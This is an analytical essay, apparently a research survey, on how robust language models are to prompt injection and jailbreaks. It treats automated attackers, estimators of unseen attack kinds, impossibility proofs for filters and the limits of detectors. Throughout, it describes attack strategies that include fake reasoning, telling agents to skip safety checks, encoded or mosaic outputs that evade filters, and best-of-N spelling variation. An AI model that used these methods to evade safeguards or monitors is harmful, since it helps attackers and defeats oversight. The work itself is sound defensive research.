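### The same models against a stronger attacker

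Two months after the Opus 5 results, Anthropic published a test in which the attacker improved and the model stayed the same. Gray Swan had trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had practiced on the 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic used for the test, and each had 200 attempts per scenario.

| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with detectors |
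|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%. Opus 5 had looked nearly immune in July, but it was the most vulnerable of the four without detectors. Neither the model nor the scenarios changed between the two columns, so the older attacker's low success rate mostly reflected that attacker's limits.

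With detectors on, the newer attacker still succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model. The detectors stopped about 80% of otherwise successful attempts on Opus 5 but only 19% on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 may already resist the more obvious attacks, so the ones that get past it would mainly be those the detectors also miss. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the model and the detectors independently, but the Sonnet 5 result suggests that both can fail on the same attacks.

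Anthropic calls this test "highly permissive" and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. An outsider usually can't practice on the exact task a victim's agent will perform, and repeated failures may attract attention. But attackers can open their own accounts and rehearse on similar tasks. Anthropic plans to use the newer attacker as its main coding test, so future models will start with much worse scores than the July results suggest.

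### When one safeguard weakens another

The September results also show that a patch for one problem can make another worse. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity detectors are meant to stop users from getting help with hacking. When they flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Many coding scenarios in the injection test looked like hacking, so the detectors sent them to Opus 4.8, which is easier to manipulate.

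With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and the attack succeeded in 9.77% of those. It succeeded in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the newer attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, and the attack succeeded in nearly nine out of ten of those. It succeeded in none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered.

The same arrangement explains why Opus 5's score against the older attacker rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when 57% of its requests went to Opus 4.8. But the arrangement doesn't explain the 90.93% against the newer attacker. If about the same share went to Opus 4.8 and all of those attacks succeeded, the attacker must still have succeeded in more than three quarters of the requests that Opus 5 answered itself.

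Fable 5.1's zero is impressive but hard to interpret. The detectors determined which requests it answered, so those may have been easier cases. Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against new ones. If it trained the newer attacker the same way, that attacker was trained against models like Opus 4.8 but never against Fable 5.1. A fair test would train an attacker directly against Fable 5.1 with the fallback switched off.

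Users' security depends on the combined system, and its weakest part is an older model that Anthropic has already improved on. Anthropic says it is working on how its detectors interact. It could send flagged requests to a model that resists injections better, or retrain Opus 4.8. Either change would patch a weakness that Anthropic itself introduced while patching something else.

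## What the flow of new attacks says about those still unfound

Companies that have patched their models for years still face new successful attacks. The supply of weaknesses may be limited and eventually run short, or it may be so large that removing one makes no difference to the next attacker. The number of successful attacks can't show which is true, because a thousand of them may use the same trick. It helps more to count the different tricks and how often each has turned up.

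Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest and want to estimate how many species they have missed. The best clue is the number of species they have caught only once. If many have turned up just once, others have probably escaped by chance, but few are probably missing when every species has turned up dozens of times.

### Two estimates from rare kinds

Suppose a contest records n successful attacks and sorts them into kinds. Let f1 be the number of kinds seen exactly once and f2 the number seen exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

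f1 / n

*Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts that Alan Turing and Irving Good developed this approach at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center. It works because any one of the n successes can be treated as the last, and it would then have been new only if no other success was of the same kind. That is true of exactly f1 of the n successes.

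The second estimate, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao, is a lower bound on the total number of kinds:

kinds seen + f1² / (2 × f2)

The second term estimates how many kinds of attack nobody has found yet. It is about right if all kinds are equally likely to turn up. If some are much rarer than others, the estimate is too low, so the result is a lower bound.

In an invented example, a contest produces 100 successful attacks of 20 kinds. Eight kinds appear once, four appear twice, and the other eight account for 84 successes. The estimated chance that the next success is of a new kind is 8/100, or 8%. The estimated total number of kinds is at least 20 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 28, so attackers have missed at least eight. Both estimates are rough because they rest on so few rare kinds, and the 8% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

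*Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes the naturalist Corbet, who trapped 118 species once and 74 twice. By the Chao1 estimate, he missed at least 94 others. A related formula by Good and Toulmin, f1 − f2 + f3 − f4 + …, predicts that he would find about 75 new species if he trapped for the same length of time again.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to software security by applying them to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program millions of semi-random inputs to make it fail. The "species" were the different paths that the inputs took through the tested program. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 5,200. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the 24-hour estimate was too low and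 the 12-hour estimate was probably too high, although neither was far off.

Böhme stresses that these estimates cover only what the same fuzzer could eventually reach from the same starting files. Similarly, estimates from an attack contest cover only the attacks that the same contestants would find if they carried on in the same way, not those that would take a better attacker.

### Overlap between two teams

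If two teams attack the same defense separately, the overlap between their findings gives another estimate:

(kinds found by team A × kinds found by team B) / kinds found by both

Suppose team A finds 20 kinds of attack, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's kinds. If it was just as likely to find any other kind, its 15 are half of all kinds, so the total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves five unfound.

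This only works if no kind of attack is easier for everyone to find than another. Security researchers have long disagreed about whether that is true of bugs. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) argued that a bug may never harm anyone if its finder keeps quiet. Thor Lancelot Simon replied on a mailing list that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla accepted that the question needed more study.

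Attackers of language models seem to fit Simon's description. At SaTML, two of the three winning attack teams independently had the model give the secret one character at a time. Debenedetti and colleagues also report that participants often assumed, correctly, that other teams' defenses would resemble their own. When two teams both try the well-known tricks first, their lists overlap heavily and the estimated total number of attacks comes out too low. It comes out too high if the teams specialize, for example if one uses only persuasion and the other only odd formatting.

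This method also requires the two teams to have the same target, and in Nasr and colleagues' tests they did not. People and an automated search attacked the same combinations of task, model and defense, but the human contestants had to make the assistant complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while an attack by the search only had to achieve the attacker's. An attack that counted for the search might have failed under the contest's rules.

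### What counts as a kind

The estimates depend heavily on what counts as one kind of attack. There is no agreed definition, whereas biologists mostly agree on what a species is, at least for butterflies. In the invented example, suppose a stricter judge decides that two of the kinds seen twice are really four kinds seen once each. Then f1 rises to 12, f2 falls to 2, and the lower bound rises from 28 kinds to 58.

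Debenedetti and colleagues counted SaTML's attacks in two ways, by the full text of the attacker's first message and by its first 20 characters.

| | Successful chats | Failed chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 5,461 | 131,602 | 137,063 |
| Distinct first messages | 1,548 | 40,668 | 40,878 |
| Distinct 20-character openings | 408 | 6,377 | 6,402 |

The published counts don't include f1 or f2, but they do limit f1, because the number of kinds seen once can't exceed the total number of kinds. The chance that the next success would begin with a new message was therefore at most 28%, and the chance that it would have a new opening was at most 7.5%. The chats are public, so anyone could calculate the exact figures.

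Neither definition matches what people usually mean by a kind of attack. Correcting a typo creates a new first message, even if the attack is otherwise unchanged. Two very different attacks could also share a first message, because about a third of successful chats had more than one attacker message, and some attackers began with a harmless question about pizza or capital cities.

The table also shows that an attack's opening has little effect on whether it succeeds. Of the 1,548 first messages that succeeded at least once, 1,338 also appear among the failures, as do 383 of the 408 openings. The same text worked in one chat and failed in another because the defense, the later messages or the model's random choices differed.

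Gray Swan's 2026 contest on concealed prompt injections provides a classification by strategy. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, one LLM labeled each submission with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 labels. The organizers grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, had another LLM condense the clusters, and edited the result by hand into 27 strategies. The three with the highest success rates were:

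- fake reasoning, which imitates the model's own thoughts (4.3% of 13,878 uses);
- telling the agent to skip its safety checks (4.1% of 13,494);
- promises of reward or threats of punishment (4.0% of 6,575).

These rates imply roughly 600, 550 and 260 successes. If the other 24 strategies also succeeded more than once, f1 is zero and the estimated chance of a new strategy is also zero. But the organizers wrote the list of strategies after seeing the attacks, then assigned every attack to categories on it. They would have put an unusual attack in the nearest category, so the list would probably have looked complete whatever the attackers had done. The simple formulas also assume one kind per success, but the attacks used four strategies each on average.

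Even if new strategies really had stopped appearing, that would be little reassurance, because attackers could keep succeeding with a strategy that every developer knew about, as each new version of it still had a chance of working. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on Gray Swan's earlier contest, listed fake reasoning among the most common successful strategies. A year later, fake reasoning had the highest success rate against newer models.

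### Copying, prizes and learning

The estimates rely on the assumption that successful attacks are independent draws from a fixed population. Attack contests violate this assumption in several ways, some of which make the estimates too high and others too low.

When attackers copy each other, the number of unseen kinds of attack looks too small. In the invented example, suppose other attackers copy four of the kinds seen once, and each copy succeeds once. Then f1 is 4, f2 is 8 and n is 104. The estimated chance of seeing a new kind falls from 8% to under 4%, and the lower bound on the total number of kinds falls from 28 to 21, although nobody has searched any further.

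Attackers also reuse their own attacks. Gray Swan's analysts looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks, all written by one person and based on the idea that the agent was inside a simulation. It worked in 21 of 41 scenarios. Three of the other four groups each came from one person.

The smallest of these five groups has six successful attacks, so none is rare by that count. But four of the five each came from a single participant, which suggests that other kinds remain unfound. Counting by participant is closer to what the formulas require, since 63 uses of a template are not 63 independent discoveries. However, the analysts grouped attacks by similarity of wording, and one person's attacks naturally resemble one another. If two people had used the same idea in different words, the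 analysts would have counted two groups.

Prizes can bias the estimates either way. The 2025 Gray Swan contest paid for the total number of successes, among other things, so a participant with a working attack had good reason to reuse it. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and let others take the prize by shortening it further. Both rules encourage repeats and near-copies, which lower the estimate of how much remains unseen. A prize for variety, like the diversity score in Amazon's tournaments, raises the estimate, because if attackers avoid repeating themselves, most kinds appear once even when few remain to be found. In the extreme case, a contest that pays only for new kinds would have f1 equal to n and an estimated novelty of 100% until the supply ran out.

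Learning is a more serious problem. Adaptive attackers improve as they go, and so do fuzzers that learn from their own results. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that standard estimators "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusted those estimates might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they indicated. The estimators would probably make the same error with attack bots that build on their near misses.

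If a contest defines a kind of attack by the scenario it breaks, a single new template that breaks five scenarios can count as five new kinds, each seen once, which raises the estimated number of unseen kinds too much. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, by Lee and Böhme, addresses the same problem in software, where parts of a program often run only when other parts do. Treating those parts as independent considerably overestimates the remaining risk.

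Chance successes have the same effect. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks against the models they had originally beaten, many failed, and even for some of the most robust models the success rate on a rerun was only somewhere above 50%. A kind of attack seen only once may therefore reflect a lucky attempt or a judging error and never matter again.

Finally, a patch changes which kinds of attack work. If a defender pools successes from before and after a patch, f1 includes kinds that no longer work, which biases the estimate upward. The pooled data also contains few examples of any weakness the patch created, which biases the estimate downward. Starting a new count after each patch avoids both errors but leaves less data. Old kinds that still work will then look new when they first reappear, so a defender should also record whether anyone had used them before.

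### Does fixing software holes use them up?

Software companies have found and fixed security holes for decades, so their records might show whether the holes ever run out. Researchers can't calculate f1 and f2 from these records, because databases usually list each hole once, however many people find it. They have instead looked at whether new reports become less frequent as a program ages.

The paper that Simon criticized, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a model in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of holes left:

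rate at time t = N × b × e^(−bt)

N is the number of holes at the start and b measures how quickly people find them. If fixing holes depletes the supply, the discovery rate should fall along this curve. If the rate stays constant, the supply is effectively infinite, and fixing one hole does little to stop attackers from finding others.

Rescorla examined four operating systems, with between 39 and 111 holes each, and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. He also grouped holes by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a convincing fall. The data were so noisy that a slow decline could easily have gone unnoticed, and Rescorla concluded only that he couldn't rule out a constant rate.

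Ozment and Schechter did find a decline in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of 7.5 years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority. They traced each security hole back to the version that introduced it and focused on the 87 already present at the start. Reports of these holes fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. They estimated that people had found 67.6% of these holes by the end, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

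Progress was still slow. Half of the old holes that people eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years. The 67.6% estimate is also fragile, because it comes from the only one of seven statistical models that fit the data acceptably. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment had earlier predicted a faster decline from a smaller data set, and later added a note pointing readers to the revised results.

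The decline seems to have continued. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years. Their counts imply about 20 OpenBSD holes a year up to 2005 and about eight a year from then to 2020. They found that OpenBSD and the Firefox browser became more secure with age, but that newer code wasn't necessarily safer than old code.

None of these studies could measure how hard people were looking. In *Software Security Economics* (2012), Neuhaus and Plattner found that the number of security fixes in Mozilla, Firefox's parent project, rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received far more attention after the discovery of a severe flaw called Heartbleed in 2014. By the end of 2016, its developers had found and fixed 91 holes, while also making the code simpler.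 *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a small number of known holes may simply mean that a project's developers aren't looking for them.

### Why language models may not follow OpenBSD

OpenBSD could run short of old vulnerabilities because most of its code stayed the same. At least 61% of the code in the last version Ozment and Schechter studied was unchanged from the first. Fixing a vulnerability in that code normally removes it for good, and the developers can check that it is gone. Retraining a language model, however, changes its response to nearly every input. Some old weaknesses disappear and others may return, so attackers have no fixed set of weaknesses to exhaust.

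Unlike a programming error, which is in a particular place, a weakness in a language model covers a vast number of possible texts, each with its own chance of working. A patch may lower that chance for some texts without bringing it to zero for any. During Gray Swan's 2026 contest, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts. The models didn't change during the contest, so attackers could reuse a successful attack, and successes would likely have continued at a steady rate even if attackers had run out of new ideas.

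Attackers' tools are also changing faster. Gray Swan's older automated attacker had few successes against Claude Opus 5, and an estimate based on them would have poorly predicted what the newer version could do.

Contest logs of attacks on language models record every attempt, including failures and repeats, so researchers can measure effort directly. Software records usually contain only the first report of each security hole.

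### Novelty rates and the cost of a new kind

Böhme's method leads to a simple measure of effort. The chance that any one attempt produces a success of a new kind is about f1 divided by the number of attempts, so attackers should expect to need

attempts / f1

before they find another new kind. The first row below adds 10,000 attempts to the earlier example. The others are variations on it, also invented.

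| Situation | Attempts | Successes | Kinds seen once | Chance next success is new | Attempts per new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,000 | 100 | 8 | 8% | 1,250 |
| Attackers share one reliable attack | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 1,250 |
| A patch blocks the eight commonest kinds | 10,000 | 16 | 8 | 50% | 1,250 |
| Every kind becomes ten times harder to find | 100,000 | 100 | 8 | 8% | 12,500 |

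In the second row, the novelty rate falls by 90% while the defense does much worse than before. A falling rate can also mean that attackers have found nearly everything they can, but it is good news only if successful attacks are also becoming rarer.

The novelty rate rises sharply in the third row because the patch worked, removing the common attacks and leaving the rare ones. Displacement would also raise the rate after a patch, as attackers switched to methods they had never needed before. The number of successes for a given amount of effort distinguishes the two cases, since it stays low if only rare attacks remain but recovers if attackers have switched methods.

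A steady rate is the hardest to interpret. It could mean that the supply is endless, as Rescorla's constant rate would, or that attackers are improving as fast as the supply shrinks. In the last row, the rate stays steady even though the defense improved tenfold. A count of new kinds of attack wouldn't show the improvement either, because attackers tried ten times as often and found just as many.

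The effort needed to find each new kind of attack still depends on who is attacking, and it tends to rise even without a patch because attackers find the easy kinds first. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested almost 300 programs and found that each additional bug found within a fixed time required exponentially more computing power. If each new bug requires doubling the number of machines, finding ten more requires about 1,000 times as many. Rising effort is therefore evidence that a patch worked only if new attackers still find the old defense easier to break.

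Some evaluations already report something close to this. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts the distinct confirmed weaknesses found per unit of time under a fixed query limit, and checks whether each one works again in independent trials. The UK AI Security Institute similarly measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, though each measurement covers only the first success. Ozment and Schechter suggested in 2006 that the cost of finding a hole might measure security better than the rate of reports does, and that the price of undiscovered holes on an open market could reveal that cost.

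The difficulty of finding an attack protects users only until someone finds it. Böhme and Falk found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find a known set of bugs again, so this is easier than finding new ones. Copying an attack is easier still, and Tensor Trust's players reused attacks that had beaten them. If experts need a week to find a new kind of attack and a stranger can paste it in a minute, the defense lasts a week against the first attacker but only a minute against everyone else until the next patch.

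## Is there a ceiling on robustness?

If experts need a week to find a new kind of attack, a better defense might make them need a year, or might stop them altogether. People who doubt that this is possible may be making any of three claims:

- Some attack always exists, whatever the defender does.
- Patching stops helping at some level, the robustness ceiling.
- Breaking the system always stays cheap.

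The existence of an attack doesn't imply that robustness has a ceiling or that attacks take little effort. Suppose each patch halves the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance never reaches zero, so an attack always exists. But each patch doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs on average, so after 20 patches the attacker needs about a million times as many.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

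Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that attackers can bring out a behavior that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one. The attacker writes sentences typical of the bad component. Since the model continues whatever text it has, each such sentence shifts weight toward that component. If each sentence adds at least β units of evidence on average, the model behaves as badly as the bad component, to within a margin ε, after about

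(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behavior rarer helps very little. Wolf and colleagues estimate β at 5 to 20 for two behaviors in Meta's Llama models. At those values, making the bad component a million times rarer lengthens the prompt by only 0.7 to 2.8 sentences. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave way after about three sentences in their test.

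Within this framework, short attacks are possible. But the proof assumes that the bad component stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one as the text grows. These assumptions may fit a disagreeable tone, one of the behaviors tested, better than instructions for a weapon, which a model has to know as well as be willing to give. The proof also doesn't rule out removing the behavior completely, limiting the length of prompts, or putting a detector in front of the model.

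*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge a model's output by its meaning. If the model can encode its answer in any way the user chooses, a filter without the code can't distinguish a harmless text from a forbidden one in disguise. It would have to block everything to guarantee catching every forbidden answer. The paper also describes mosaic prompts, in which a user requests harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something forbidden. In the extreme case, the filter permits only two outputs, and the user can still get the forbidden answer one bit at a time by letting one output stand for 0 and the other for 1.

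That last attack is always possible, but at eight bits per character and one bit per conversation, a 2,000-character answer would take 16,000 conversations, which a company could easily notice. A mosaic also requires the user to know how the pieces fit together. A model that supplies single letters reveals nothing, because anyone who can put them in the right order already has the answer.

The proof about encoded answers assumes a model that follows encoding instructions perfectly and a filter that sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't apply to filters that combine inputs with outputs, and they didn't consider methods that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's newer classifiers do both. Mosaics are harder to stop, as testers showed when they split up hacking tasks in attacks on Claude Fable 5.1. Against mosaics, Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security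 measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on prompt filters that run much faster than the model they guard. Their attacker hides instructions in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the instructions, but a filter without that much time can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

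The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, and it applies to a model built to solve them. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model may be contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. The result doesn't rule out other defenses, such as a filter as powerful as the model, a filter that reads the model's internal activity, or training the model to refuse.

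They prove a similar result for output filters, even ones with more computing power than the model, but only for harm that is itself hard to recognize. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to check for, as when an assistant may send mail only to listed addresses.

All three papers therefore prove that attacks exist under certain conditions. None of them identifies a level at which patching stops helping.

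### A measured plateau in image recognition

The best evidence for a ceiling comes from image classifiers, because researchers have attacked the same problem for years. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the attacker may change each color value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

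A 2019 model on the leaderboard classified 59.53% of the attacked images correctly. The record was 71% until *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 74%. Without attacks, the best classifiers classify nearly 100% of images correctly.

The record appears to have stood since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, and *VanillaBench* (2026) lists 98 models from the leaderboard, none published after 2024. Progress may have become too hard, or researchers may have moved on to language models.

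Bartoldson and colleagues give a reason to think it became too hard. They trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the results to

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Larger models and more data shrink the first two terms but not E, so accuracy levels off, at about 90% by their estimate. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Their record-setting model needed a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as much.

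They also showed people some of the images that fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. In about a tenth of the attacked images, the changes had made the original label wrong. Part of this ceiling therefore comes from the test, which counts a classifier as wrong even when it labels such an image as a person would.

The 90% figure is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude from a formula with a built-in floor. It also applies to only one way of training, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and network designs to help. But even a few more points would take so much compute with this method that it has a ceiling in practice. Attacks still take little compute, only dozens of passes through the network per image according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*.

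The numbers for image classifiers don't apply to language models. An attacker can rewrite an entire email, whereas the image attacker can make only tiny changes. But a defender can check an email assistant's actions against the user's request or take away its permissions, and an image classifier has nothing comparable to check.

### What a patch adds to the attacker's costs

If an attack always exists, a defender can still try to make it too expensive, as Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend.

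Results from the LLMail-Inject contest can be converted into effort. Attackers succeeded with 0.81% of emails before the patches and 0.34% afterward. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 300 attempts, this gives an attacker about a 91% chance of at least one success before the patches and 64% after them. The patches cut the success rate per attempt by more than half, so the attacker now needs about 720 attempts to reach 91%. At the contest's limit of one email per minute, that takes 12 hours instead of five.

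Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. If attempts succeeded 1.62% of the time against half of the targets and never against the other half, the average would still be 0.81%, but 300 attempts on each target would break just under half of them, not 91%.

Measuring each target separately can cause the opposite error. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried harmful requests 100 times each and put each request's success rate into the formula. A request that never succeeded got a rate of zero, so the formula predicted that it never would. For 1,000 attempts, the predictions missed by 12 percentage points on average and were almost always too low. For one attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the formula predicted that 77% of requests would succeed at least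 once, but 93% did. The researchers cut the average error to 1.7 points by assuming that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, which allows a request that failed every time to still have a small chance of success.

Attempts may also be too similar. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N attempts count as N only if the messages vary or the system's responses have some randomness. It recommends reporting the share of responses that are distinct.

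The formula also fails when attackers learn, because a long run of failures may come just before a success. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 batches of ten attacks to reach its worst leak, compared with ten batches for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have been a weaker attacker as well as a stronger defender.

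### Success over thousands of attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how success grows over as many as 10,000 attempts. Their program repeats a harmful request with random changes to its spelling and capitalization until the model complies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 requests when each was sent once unaltered, 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. When the researchers reused messages that had worked, the messages worked again only about 20% of the time.

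The share of requests broken within N attempts roughly followed

−log(share broken) = a × N^(−b)

The exponent b was similar for many models, but the value of a varied considerably. A patch that raises a without changing b multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs to break a given share of requests by a fixed factor. If b is 0.3, for example, doubling a multiplies that number by about ten.

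*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the exponent is fixed. In Biroli's model, extremely resistant requests are rarer than a power law implies, so the share of unbroken requests falls ever faster as attempts increase. The model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, correctly predicted results for 10,000. If it is right, defenders who extrapolate a power law will overestimate how many requests stay safe. However, Biroli tested only small open LLMs and mostly altered their internal representation of the request, which an outsider can't do to a commercial chatbot.

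These curves show no clear ceiling. Hughes and colleagues found that a few of theirs flattened, but they attribute this to grading errors that stopped the search too early. But the models tested were small or are now old, and most had no separate detectors. Fixed disguises almost never worked on Claude Fable 5.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that a model trained to write jailbreaks did better on the first attempt, but random spelling changes overtook it by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal. A defender who tests a patch with one attempt per request may therefore block the wrong attack.

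A patch can even make one kind of attack easier while making others harder. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the small open model Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. They allowed ten attempts per request and measured the computation needed to break half of the requests, in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
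| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Rewriting by another LLM | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient attack | 36% | 67% | Never reached half | 189.0 |

The training increased the effort needed for rewriting by 43%, but attackers can use templates instead, which took only 16% more. Either attack took at most an hour on one graphics processor for 200 requests, an average of at most 18 seconds each.

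This model was therefore easy to break both before and after the patch. But the UK AI Security Institute's experts have needed hours to find a universal jailbreak for a better-defended model.

### How false alarms limit detectors

Defenders could make attacks much harder by blocking anything slightly suspicious, but they would also block ordinary users. The problem is worst when attacks are rare. Suppose an email service handles a million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Each day the detector would catch about 95 attacks and wrongly flag about 10,000 legitimate messages.

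| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged messages are attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, and raising the threshold that far would normally lower recall. The detector also misses 5% of attacks, so an attacker who makes 45 independent attempts has a 90% chance of evading it at least once.

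Adding detectors raises recall but usually adds false alarms. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, together they flag 4.9%. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured the false positive rates of LLMail-Inject's defenses, separately and combined, on 1,000 Enron emails. That sample is too small to confirm the rate a large service needs. Even with no false alarms in 1,000 emails, the true rate could be 0.3%, which would block 3,000 messages a day at a service that handles a million harmless ones.

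For a detector that sees only the text, there is a mathematical limit:

recall ≤ false positive rate + distance

Total variation distance measures how much the attackers' texts, as a group, differ from harmless ones. It ranges from 0, when the two groups have the same distribution, to 1, when they never overlap. With a distance of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no detector can catch more than 20.1% of attacks. Better training can't raise that limit, and attackers can lower it by writing more like ordinary office workers, as long as their attacks still work.

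This ceiling applies only to detectors that lack other information. A detector that also receives the sender's identity and the user's request has more ways to tell the groups apart. The time-lock result from Ball and colleagues adds another limit, because a fast filter may be unable to recognize a difference that exists.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

The balance could also change as both sides get more computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Larger models weren't reliably more robust without special training. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on new attacks against the current version, attack success rates on several tasks fell from over 90% to under 20% after five cycles, and later to under 5%.

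At every model size, however, the attacker's required computation grew more slowly than the defender's. If it grew with the square root of the defender's, for instance, the defender would have to use four times as much computation to double what the attacker needs. Larger models narrowed this gap, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continued. The comparison also leaves out an advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, while this kind of attacker has to repeat the computation for every text.

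Larger models were better at resisting some unfamiliar attacks but not others. The training attacks always came at the end of the prompt. Larger models also learned to resist attacks placed 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted attacks at the beginning.

Attackers can use larger models too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues' 2026 tests fit this pattern, since Gemini 4 Argon broke some tasks when attacking itself, while weaker Gemini models broke none. The strongest model may therefore look safest at release, and the same model may become easier to break once attackers can use an equally capable one.

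Giving a model more time to reason generally helps the defender. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robustness increased with reasoning time in OpenAI's o1 models. Attackers could try to make the models think less, which worked better on the smaller o1-mini than on o1-preview, but a monitor could watch for unusually short reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that smaller open models also resisted prompt injection and kept secrets better when they reasoned longer. But longer reasoning made the models less robust when attackers could see it, because a secret can leak in the reasoning even if it never appears in the answer.

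Longer reasoning also costs money on every request, including harmless ones. In the email example, the service would pay for longer reasoning on 10,000 messages for every attack it received. It could avoid most of that cost by reasoning longer only about suspicious messages, but then an attack that looks like ordinary mail would get only the shorter reasoning.
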